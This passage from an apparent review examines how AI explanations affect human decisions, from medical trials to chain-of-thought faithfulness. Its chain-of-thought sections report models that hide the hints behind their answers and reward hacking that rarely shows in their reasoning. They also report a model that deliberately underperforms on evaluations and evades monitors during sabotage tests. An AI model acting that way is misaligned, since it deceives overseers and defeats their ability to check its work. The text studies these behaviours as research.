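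*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with a real decision, using the meal photographs from the last section. A simulated AI system classified 24 meals by whether their fat content was above a threshold, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either with four similar meals or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 participants learned the true fat content of each meal and predicted the system's answer. In the decision task, participants saw the system's answer and decided for themselves whether the meal was above the threshold.

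Participants trusted and preferred the similar meals in the proxy task, but the list of ingredients in the real task. A designer who relied on the proxy task would have wrongly expected users to prefer the similar meals.

Participants' preferences in the real task were not a good guide either. They preferred the list of ingredients but recognised the system's errors better when they saw similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can choose how much attention to give it. They also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when a misleading explanation hid the bias than when a truthful one revealed it.

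*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and reaches a similar view. Trust is an attitude, while appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will usually be right without detecting any errors. The participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, so researchers have rarely applied even the better measures to experts.

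Confidence has the same weakness. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 students on visual puzzles in which they had to infer a missing panel from a pattern of shapes. They answered once alone, once after seeing an AI system's answer, and once after seeing an explanation.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
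| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI system's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With the answer and an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer made the students more accurate without making them more confident, and the explanation raised only their confidence. If the researchers had not measured accuracy as well, they would have concluded that the explanation was the useful part.

### Answers that are cheap to check

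Some explanations make it much easier to check an answer than to find it. Suppose a program reports that 8,051 is not a prime number because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Finding those factors by hand would take a while, but checking them takes a single multiplication. An ideal reasoner would know the answer from the number alone, so this explanation adds no information in the sense of the proof, but it saves a real person a lot of work.

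The explanation also doesn't need to be faithful. Multiplying the factors proves that 8,051 isn't prime even if the program found them by a different route from the one it reports. The explanation is useful because it is about the number, so the user can check it without knowing how the program works.

Fok and Weld (2024) argue that explanations help decision-makers only when they help them verify the AI's advice, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) also emphasise the effort of checking. On this view, most explanations fail because they don't reduce that effort. A saliency map on a chest X-ray shows a doctor where to look, but she still has to read the X-ray herself to find out whether the diagnosis is right, as she would without the map. A list of influential features helps even less, since the patient's age may be the most important feature whether or not the diagnosis is correct.

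Guo and colleagues disagree that an explanation has to be verifiable to be useful. It might help just by revealing that the model is unreliable, so that the person relies on her own knowledge, like the doctor who goes back to the lungs. This seems logically right, but it is harder in practice, because people have to notice the warning and then solve the case themselves. In the trial led by Jabbour, heatmaps that highlighted bone density gave clinicians such a warning, and it didn't help them.

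The cost of checking could also explain why results depend on the task. Cohen and colleagues ran two further experiments, one with the visual puzzles and one with logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose ten questions for each so that the AI system was right on exactly six. There were 20 students in each group, and these are the average accuracies:

| Support | Visual puzzles | Logic questions |
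|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | – |
| Answer only | Between 53.5% and 60.5% for all kinds of support | 48.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | " | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | – | 55.5% |
| Answer and a probability for each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |

No kind of support did significantly better than the answer alone on the visual puzzles, but the language model's explanation raised accuracy on the logic questions by 24 percentage points. The students who saw this explanation were the only group to beat the AI system's own 60% accuracy on the logic questions, so they weren't just accepting its answers.

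Students who saw the explanation agreed with 89.2% of the system's correct answers, compared with 62.5% for those who saw only the answer. When the system was wrong, students with the explanation found the correct answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it, but they still failed to correct more than half of the system's errors.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of the explanation may matter. A logic question and its explanation are both in words, so a reader can compare each step of the argument with the text. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate the explanation back into shapes. This fits the idea that explanations help more when they take less effort to check, but the experiments can't confirm it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 explained the logic questions. ChatGPT-5's explanations may have been better. The expert's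 explanations were also in words, and they helped much less.

With only 20 students per group, the size of the gain is uncertain, but it is far above the pooled average. That is a good reason not to assume that explanations can never help much.

### Following right and wrong advice alike

An explanation can make advice more persuasive without making it easier to judge. Suppose an AI system is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a person is right in 75. Both are right in 65 cases and both are wrong in 10. They disagree in the other 25, and the system is right in 15 of those. If an explanation persuades the person to accept the system's answer in ten of these 25 cases, chosen at random, she will gain about six correct answers and lose about four, which improves her score by about two points in 100.

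So even a very persuasive explanation may barely improve accuracy when a person and a system are about equally good. An explanation that helped her tell the 15 cases from the other 10 could improve it much more.

The hotel review experiment provides some evidence for this kind of persuasion. Participants whose display highlighted ten random words improved by 7 percentage points, while those who saw a genuine heatmap improved by 10. The random words had no connection with the output, so they can't have helped anyone understand it. They may have made the advice look better supported or made people read the reviews more carefully.

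Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*. They asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job in insurance and finance. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a score from an algorithm. The score was accurate for three applicants, but the researchers had lowered it by 40% for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had affected the score.

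The charts for the lowered scores were supposed to reveal the error to anyone who compared them with the applicants' CVs. One chart showed a strongly negative bar for an applicant's final grade and a negative bar for her English, although her CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English.

Participants moved an average of 27 points away from the lowered scores and 15 points away from the accurate ones, on a 100-point scale. But those with the charts stayed closer to the lowered scores than those without. The charts made no significant difference for accurate scores. The charts also made people feel they understood the algorithm better (3.04 on a five-point scale, against 2.58 without them).

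This finding was exploratory. Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted that explanations would make wrong scores more surprising, but the data didn't support that. Only about 40% of the participants had recruiting experience, though experience didn't change the results. The finding does agree with earlier experiments, including one by Bansal and colleagues, which Hunsicker and colleagues cite as evidence that explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong advice.

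An explanation may also push the same person in both directions at once. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an initial answer, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw SHAP values. The researchers had tampered with some of the input data so that the system was wrong half the time.

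Overall, participants who found the system more transparent were more likely to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one (a total association of 0.17). They tended to consider the system more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more wrong switches. These two indirect associations added up to 0.43, which outweighed the direct association of −0.26. The direct association was negative because, after controlling for their other attitudes, participants who found the system more transparent were less likely to make a wrong switch.

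The evidence for these separate paths is weak, because Matschak and colleagues randomised only the explanations. Participants rated the system after finishing the task, so people who had often followed it may have called it competent to justify what they had done. The explanations themselves had only a small effect. Receiving SHAP values had a correlation of 0.105 with switching to a wrong answer, which could easily be due to chance with 200 people. If the paths are real, an explanation can affect people's thinking in several ways while hardly changing their average accuracy.

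### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also misread an explanation that is true. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024), 200 participants saw explanations of two models simple enough to guarantee that the explanations were faithful. Each explanation was a description of the model's structure, a picture of how its output changes with its inputs, a counterfactual, or a chart of feature importance. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and another about something it left open.

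People were better at recognising what an explanation conveyed than at noticing what it did not settle. They found the pictures and importance charts easiest to understand, but also over-interpreted them most. Counterfactuals and descriptions of the model's structure were harder to understand but misled people less.

The refused applicant in the credit example could easily make this kind of mistake. If she learns only that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, she might wrongly infer that her short employment record didn't matter.

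Xuan and colleagues measured comprehension, not decisions, so their experiment can't show how much harm such mistakes do. But their results on confidence give reason to worry that decision-makers won't notice their own errors. Participants who understood what an explanation conveyed were rightly more confident than those who didn't. For information that the explanation left open, however, those who misread it were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

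## Can a language model's stated reasoning serve as an explanation?

A language model can give reasons for its answer in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a heatmap or a list of numbers. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who saw such text did much better on logic questions than those who saw only the answer. Much of the recent research is about reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

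A reader can treat a chain of thought as a report of what produced the answer or as an argument that the answer is right. The same text can be good as one and bad as the other. "C, because the user seemed to expect C" might be a faithful report, but it gives no reason to believe C. A sound textbook argument for C could convince a reader who checks every step, even if the model would have answered B without a hint from the user.

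### Adding a hint to the question

To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers plant a cue whose effect they can measure, much as Adebayo and colleagues planted hospital tags in X-rays. Turpin and colleagues did this with language models in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes cues they used, such as attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the answer labels in a pattern. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

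Later experiments follow the same steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to that option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the cases kept in step 3 that pass step 4:

$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{|\text{influenced}\cap\text{acknowledged}|}{|\text{influenced}|}$$

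Suppose a model answers B to a biology question, but switches to C when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If its chain of thought discusses only enzymes, it omits the one thing that changed between the two runs. The reasoning about enzymes may also have influenced the answer, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the professor's opinion did.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long, careful-looking chain of thought is no sign of faithfulness.

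Chen and colleagues also studied models that learned during training to exploit hints for a higher score, a behavior called reward hacking. This behavior appeared in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time. That is a serious limitation for developers, who read explanations partly to find shortcuts like these.

### Twelve models and two ways of scoring them

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. The models answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer the hint suggested, and its chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't consistently more faithful.

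These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's main measure used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the chain of thought relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second measure searched for words such as "professor", counted any match as faithful, and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other language models.

| Hint | Main measure | Second measure |
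|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint moved the suggested answer to the first position. It changed very few answers, so Young left it out of this comparison.

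The professor's row has the widest gap. Presumably many chains of thought mentioned the professor but gave other reasons for the answer. This implies that the answer would have been the same without the hint, which is false if the hint caused the change. The stricter measure therefore seems closer to measuring faithfulness.

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in this experiment and 39% in the one by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A single percentage therefore can't describe how faithful a model is in general.

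The rates may also be too low, because a model can change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. Suppose that adding any irrelevant sentence would change 6% of answers, and that a third of those changes would be to the suggested option by chance. The experiment would then wrongly count 2% of all runs as influenced by the hint. The hint about an earlier conversation changed only about 11% of answers, so chance changes would make up nearly a fifth of the cases attributed to it. Adding a neutral sentence to the questions would show how common such changes are.

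However, the hints all pointed to wrong answers, which may have inflated the rates. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Cues in ordinary use are often helpful, as a referring doctor's suspicion usually is.

### What the reader actually sees

Reasoning models usually produce a chain of thought and then a final answer addressed to the user. Young searched both texts for words that referred to the hint. On average, these words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

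Young takes this to mean that the models systematically suppress their acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler interpretation is that final answers are short and omit most of what came before. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will rarely learn about the hint.

Many users can't read the full chain of thought. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, point out that products often hide it, replace it with a summary by a smaller model, or display only labels such as "analysing". Experiments on the full text provide little evidence of how faithful such a summary is, because the smaller model may leave out what the original model included.

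### Unfaithful text without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, so a model might be unfaithful about them and still be faithful otherwise. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without hints. One sign is a model contradicting itself, such as answering "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. If it gives a separate argument for each answer, the arguments probably didn't determine the answers. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

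Researchers can also alter the chain of thought. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains short, reworded them or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If a serious mistake in the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't depend on that step. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. Young adds that the text mattered much more on some tasks than on others.

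All these experiments compare texts and answers. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally. A chain of thought could mention every hint and still describe the rest of the computation wrongly.

### Adding 36 and 59

In a few cases, researchers have compared a model's account of its method with the internal computation. In 2025, they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum at around 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95.

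When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. This is probably because the model learned to explain arithmetic from text by people, who do carry the 1, but developed its own method during training. On a related task, the researchers replaced the internal signal for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9". The last digit of the answer changed from 5 to 8, which is good evidence that the model uses this pathway.

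This explanation came too late to influence the answer, but a chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it. The researchers also traced how the model handled a request to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, after a user had suggested that the result was 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It worked backwards from the suggestion, and its chain of thought gave the cosine as 0.8, because 0.8 × 5 = 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to match it.

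On an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, the model's internal computation matched its written steps, and misleading suggestions didn't change the result. A chain of thought can therefore be faithful on a problem the model can solve and unfaithful on one it can't, though the written steps look like ordinary reasoning in both cases.

These examples are few, and the researchers chose them because the tracing had worked. Their method captures only part of the computation even for short inputs, and people need hours to understand the results. The method can prove that a particular explanation is false, but a doctor couldn't use it to check an explanation before deciding on a treatment.

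### Reading the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour

Developers also monitor chains of thought for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. A chain of thought does not have to be fully faithful for this purpose. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that an incomplete or partly inaccurate chain of thought can still be informative if it tends to reveal the behaviour developers worry about.

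Difficult tasks offer some protection here. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each word. Adding 36 and 59 fits within that limit. A long plan may not, in which case the model has to write down intermediate steps and use them later. Someone who reads those steps has a good chance of noticing what the plan is for.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, reports that this kind of monitoring has become less dependable. Astra can control the content of its chain of thought better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being detected, and it could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage tasks.

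OpenAI notes that most of these findings come from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that in its other evaluations Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also seen no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Even so, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

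The direction of change matters more than these qualifications to anyone who hopes to use the text as an explanation. A chain of thought from Astra with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than one from its predecessor, though a suspicious sentence is still a good reason to investigate.

Future model designs could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that runs its internal activity through the same layers several times. This lets a model do more computation without writing anything down. The safety experts in the article were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody can read the reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains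 of thought readable.

### When an unfaithful argument misleads a doctor

A doctor often doesn't need to know whether a chain of thought is faithful, because she can check its claims herself. If it states that a liver cyst has a calcified wall, she can look at the scan. She can check the argument without knowing what happened inside the model, just as she could check proposed factors of 8,051 by multiplying them.

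Faithfulness matters when she treats the model as an independent second opinion. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely diseases, and a referring doctor's note names one of them. The doctor and the model are each right 80% of the time. If they err independently, they are right in about 94% of the cases where they agree (0.64 out of 0.68). But if the model followed the note, as the models in the hint experiments often followed the professor, its agreement adds no evidence and the diagnosis is right only 80% of the time.

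A chain of thought that discussed only the scan would hide this difference. The doctor might check every statement in it, find them all true, and still be too confident, because true observations about a scan often fit both diseases. She could guard against this by running the model without the note, so that its answer wouldn't depend on the referring doctor's opinion.

### A trial with radiologists

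In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether displayed reasoning helps doctors make diagnoses. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

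One group worked without AI. The others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, a language model first released in 2023: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with a chain of thought. The chain of thought averaged 189 words, three times as long as the single diagnosis.

| Support | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) |
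|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – |
| Diagnosis only | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses | 30 | 65% (top choice), 80% (any of the five) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Diagnosis and chain of thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who received the chain of thought were also 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who received only a diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). This is about one and a half more correct diagnoses per 20 patients, and far larger than the average gain from explanations in Haag's meta-analysis.

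But prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as the text around them, and it was right about 16 of the 20 patients instead of 15. If radiologists follow correct advice 90% of the time, that one extra correct diagnosis alone could raise their average accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. The actual gain is probably smaller, because some radiologists would have diagnosed that patient correctly anyway.

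Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the group with the chain of thought still did significantly better than the group with the diagnosis alone. They then looked only at patients for whom the advice was equally good or equally bad in every group, and found no significant effect of the chain of thought. They point out that this comparison excludes the patients for whom AI support made the most difference. It also has fewer cases, so a real effect is harder to detect.

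A cleaner experiment would have GPT-4 reason step by step about every patient, then show one group the diagnosis with the reasoning and another group only the diagnosis. Because both groups would receive the same advice, any difference in accuracy would come from seeing the reasoning.

### Better at following, not at catching errors

Spitzer and colleagues believe the chain of thought helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The rates at which radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 offer limited support for this, because the chain of thought did not make them more likely to reject a wrong diagnosis than the diagnosis alone did. When the diagnosis was wrong, the group with the chain of thought agreed with it 30.4% of the time. The group that saw only a diagnosis agreed 25.0% of the time when the accompanying text was otherwise correct and 30.6% when it wasn't.

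Displayed reasoning looks better when compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the list accepted a wrong top choice 63.3% or 80.0% of the time, again depending on the accompanying text. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for other possibilities. This is evidence against the list, not evidence that displayed reasoning exposes errors.

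When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists who saw its chain of thought agreed with the diagnosis 90.8% of the time if the chain of thought was correct, and slightly more often, 94.0%, if it contained errors. Radiologists who saw only a diagnosis agreed 90.1% or 81.2% of the time, depending on whether the chain of thought was correct. Much of the benefit may have come from better advice and a greater willingness to follow it.

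GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists. As in the melanoma experiment, participants could therefore have improved their scores just by agreeing with the advice more often.

Trials that didn't display the AI's reasoning show a similar pattern. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI support did improve diagnosis, but doctors working with the AI system were not clearly better than the system alone.

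The radiology trial, like most experiments on older systems, used written cases rather than real patients, and nobody measured whether the diagnoses would have led to harm. The cases were also public, so GPT-4 might have encountered some of them in training. Spitzer and colleagues asked the model to continue shortened case descriptions and found no sign that it had memorised the cases.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

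A language model can present sources with its answer, which gives readers something outside the model to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from a system called CORA, along with passages from guidelines and textbooks. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

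Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones, a net gain of 87 in 736 decisions. The physicians' ratings of the passages were closely related to what they did next:

| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
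| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues call the second row a safety risk. When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage about the right disease or drug may look like proof to someone who reads it quickly, even though no source could have established a wrong answer.

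The difference between 92.0% and 34.8% is large, but it comes from only 48 decisions, and the experiment didn't assign the supportive passages at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who had begun to find the answer convincing might have rated the passages more generously. Questions with misleading passages may also have been harder.

The experiment also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show that citations made physicians more vulnerable to wrong answers overall. Citations may have prevented as many errors as they caused, because physicians were very good at resisting wrong answers when the passages seemed unhelpful. The experiment tested quoted sources rather than displayed reasoning, but it is relevant to chains of thought because both can make an answer seem better supported than it is.

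Bokov and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Umerenkov and colleagues that gives more direct evidence about explanations. In that study, a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

In ordinary use, people may check less than the physicians in Chanda's experiment, who had to rate every passage before they could continue. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click on a link to verify them.

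### Should people see the reasoning at all?

Lack and colleagues think that developers and users should stop asking language models to give people reasons for their outputs. They accept that a chain of thought can improve a model's answers and help developers moderate them, but they object to presenting it to users as an explanation.

Their argument has two steps. Phrases such as "I initially assumed X, but on reflection" sound like a person thinking, so readers are more likely to treat the system as able to reason and judge. They defer to it only if they also believe it knows more than they do, and decades of publicity about machines outperforming experts have encouraged that belief. In the strongest form of deference, a reader stops weighing the evidence and lets the system's judgement replace her own.

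The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, and Lack and colleagues add that a chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference. The radiology trial only partly supports them. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed correct advice somewhat more often than those who saw only a diagnosis, but they didn't accept wrong advice noticeably more often. If the reasoning had replaced their own judgement, one would expect them to have accepted more wrong advice too.

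A general ban on displayed reasons therefore seems too strong, since it would have deprived the students in Cohen's experiment of explanations that helped them. But the objection is much stronger against the parts of a chain of thought that narrate a thinking process. A doctor can check a statement about a calcified cyst wall against the scan, but she can't check whether the model considered another diagnosis and rejected it. Researchers could test how much the narration matters by giving one group claims about a patient as a first-person account of reasoning and another group the same claims as a plain list.

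## What can decision-makers use instead of post-hoc explanations?

If explaining a black box's output does little to help the person deciding a case, one alternative is to replace the black box with a model that people can read. Another is to keep the black box and rely on evidence that it works. A third is to change the software so that it helps people test their own ideas instead of recommending an answer and explaining it. These approaches can be combined, but supporters of the first blame the model for the problem, supporters of the second blame the demand for explanations, and supporters of the third blame the habit of giving people a recommendation.

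### A model that people can read

According to Miller, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models instead of black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Interpretable models avoid the risk that a separate explanation will misrepresent the model, because they don't need one.

The simplest kind is a scoring rule. Suppose a lender gives an applicant 2 points for a missed payment, 1 for a short employment record and 1 for using more than half of her available credit. The total gives her risk of default:

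| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 6% | 11% | 20% | 33% | 50% |

Behind this table is the formula

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{2^{\text{points}}}{16}$$

where p is the risk and the left-hand side is the odds of default. Each point doubles the odds. If the lender refuses anyone above 25%, then three points mean refusal. An applicant with a missed payment and a short employment record has three, and a loan officer can see that she would have got the loan without either one. If the officer also knows that the missed payment was the bank's own mistake, she can take off two points and read the corrected risk, 11%, from the table. She couldn't do that with a list of Shapley values, which don't give the output for a different applicant.

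An additive model works in the same way, with curves instead of points. The reader finds the patient's age on one graph and her blood pressure on another, then adds the heights of the curves at those values. Doing this for all 56 terms of the pneumonia model described earlier is tedious, so a doctor is more likely to study the graphs before the hospital adopts the model than at the bedside.

Simple models can be less accurate when features interact. In the lender's model C, an applicant with both a missed payment and a short employment record has a 60% risk. A scoring rule that exactly matched the model's other three risks would give her 49%. Adding a term for the pair fixes this, but a model with many such terms is no longer simple.

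On real data, simple models are often only slightly less accurate than complex ones. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, used 20 facts about each person in a sample of 7,708 people in Germany to predict whether they earned more than the median. More complex methods, such as XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, were not significantly better than logistic regression. The credit models compared earlier were also within a few points of one another. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 and concludes that researchers have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But the choice of simple model matters, since neural networks clearly beat logistic regression in the old pneumonia project.

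The income, credit and pneumonia data are tables whose columns people already understand. An X-ray is a grid of pixels, and a rule that gave points to single pixels would be unreadable. Developers can have people or software record meaningful signs first, such as an irregular border, and then build a rule that adds up points for those signs. If a neural network records the signs, though, that step is still a black box.

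Miller doubts that a readable model supports decisions, even when it is as accurate as its rivals, because the person using it still has to work out the options and trade-offs herself. Kornowicz also cites a finding by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that more transparency can make a model harder to understand. One reply is that the main benefit comes before the decision, when someone reviews the whole model and removes a dangerous rule. That is a good reason to prefer interpretable models for tabular data, where they lose so little accuracy. It doesn't help much with images, and the loan officer still needs to know how often the rule is right.

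### A record of good performance

The philosopher Alex John London, also writing in 2019, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Doctors have long used effective treatments without knowing why they work, and he sees no reason to hold AI systems to a higher standard. When the underlying causes are unknown, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one leaves some patients undiagnosed and gives others unnecessary tests. In 2021 Ghassemi and colleagues likewise recommended thorough validation instead of explanations of individual outputs.

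Durán and Jongsma apply the reliabilism described earlier to medicine, for example to justify trusting a chemotherapy dose that nobody can explain. Their standard requires more than a high test score. Buijsman gives the example of a system that predicts criminality from photographs of faces. Even if it did well on a test set, it would fail their standard, because experts know that face shape is not a sound indicator of crime.

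Testing shows a decision-maker how often model B is right at her own hospital, which an explanation of B omitted. This is the strongest argument for London's view. A hospital that tests B on 100 of its own patients before using it will find that the model is no better than chance there, even if no one discovers the scanner's mark.

A test shows how a system behaves only under the conditions in which people ran it. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Developers can test for that mistake only once they have thought of it or seen it happen.

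Continuous monitoring helps, but it can be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose a model is right about 90% of patients, and a new scanner then reduces its accuracy to 50% for one patient in 20. Overall accuracy falls only to 88%. Once a hospital knows the true diagnoses of 900 patients, it can measure accuracy with a standard error of about one percentage point, so it could only just detect this two-point fall. By then, the model would have misdiagnosed about half of the 45 affected patients. Measuring accuracy separately for each scanner would reveal the problem much sooner, but someone has to know that the scanner matters, which an explanation can suggest. If saliency maps highlight a scanner's mark, the hospital has a reason to retest the model whenever it replaces a scanner.

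### When an accurate system doesn't improve decisions

Buijsman's main objection to London is that in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the decision after seeing the system's output, so the system's accuracy is not the accuracy of the decisions. This objection would hold even if conditions never changed.

In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system made worse decisions than those with a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time and clicked less, which suggests they had stopped checking.

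People can also waste good advice by ignoring it. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants whether hotel reviews were deceptive and gave them a system that was right 86% of the time. When participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Buijsman reports that they were right 55.5% of the time without the advice and 53.9% with it. These figures are hard to reconcile, since switching at random in the other 28% of disagreements should have raised accuracy by more than eight points. Either people switched mainly when the system was wrong or the two figures don't measure the same thing, so the 72% is the safer figure to rely on.

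Publishing a system's accuracy may not correct such habits. In a study by Yin and colleagues, participants who were told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those told it was 60% accurate agreed with it 75% of the time. This difference was far smaller than the stated accuracies justified.

A defender of London can reply that hospitals should test the decisions as well as the model. *From Tool to Teammate* reports such a test, a randomised trial in which clinicians diagnosed written cases. Average scores were 75% for clinicians with conventional resources, 85% for those who saw the AI system's opinion first and 82% for those who saw it after forming their own. The system alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different. Buijsman concedes that the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque system if it leads to better decisions, but he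 doubts that this will happen often when people can only accept or reject an output.

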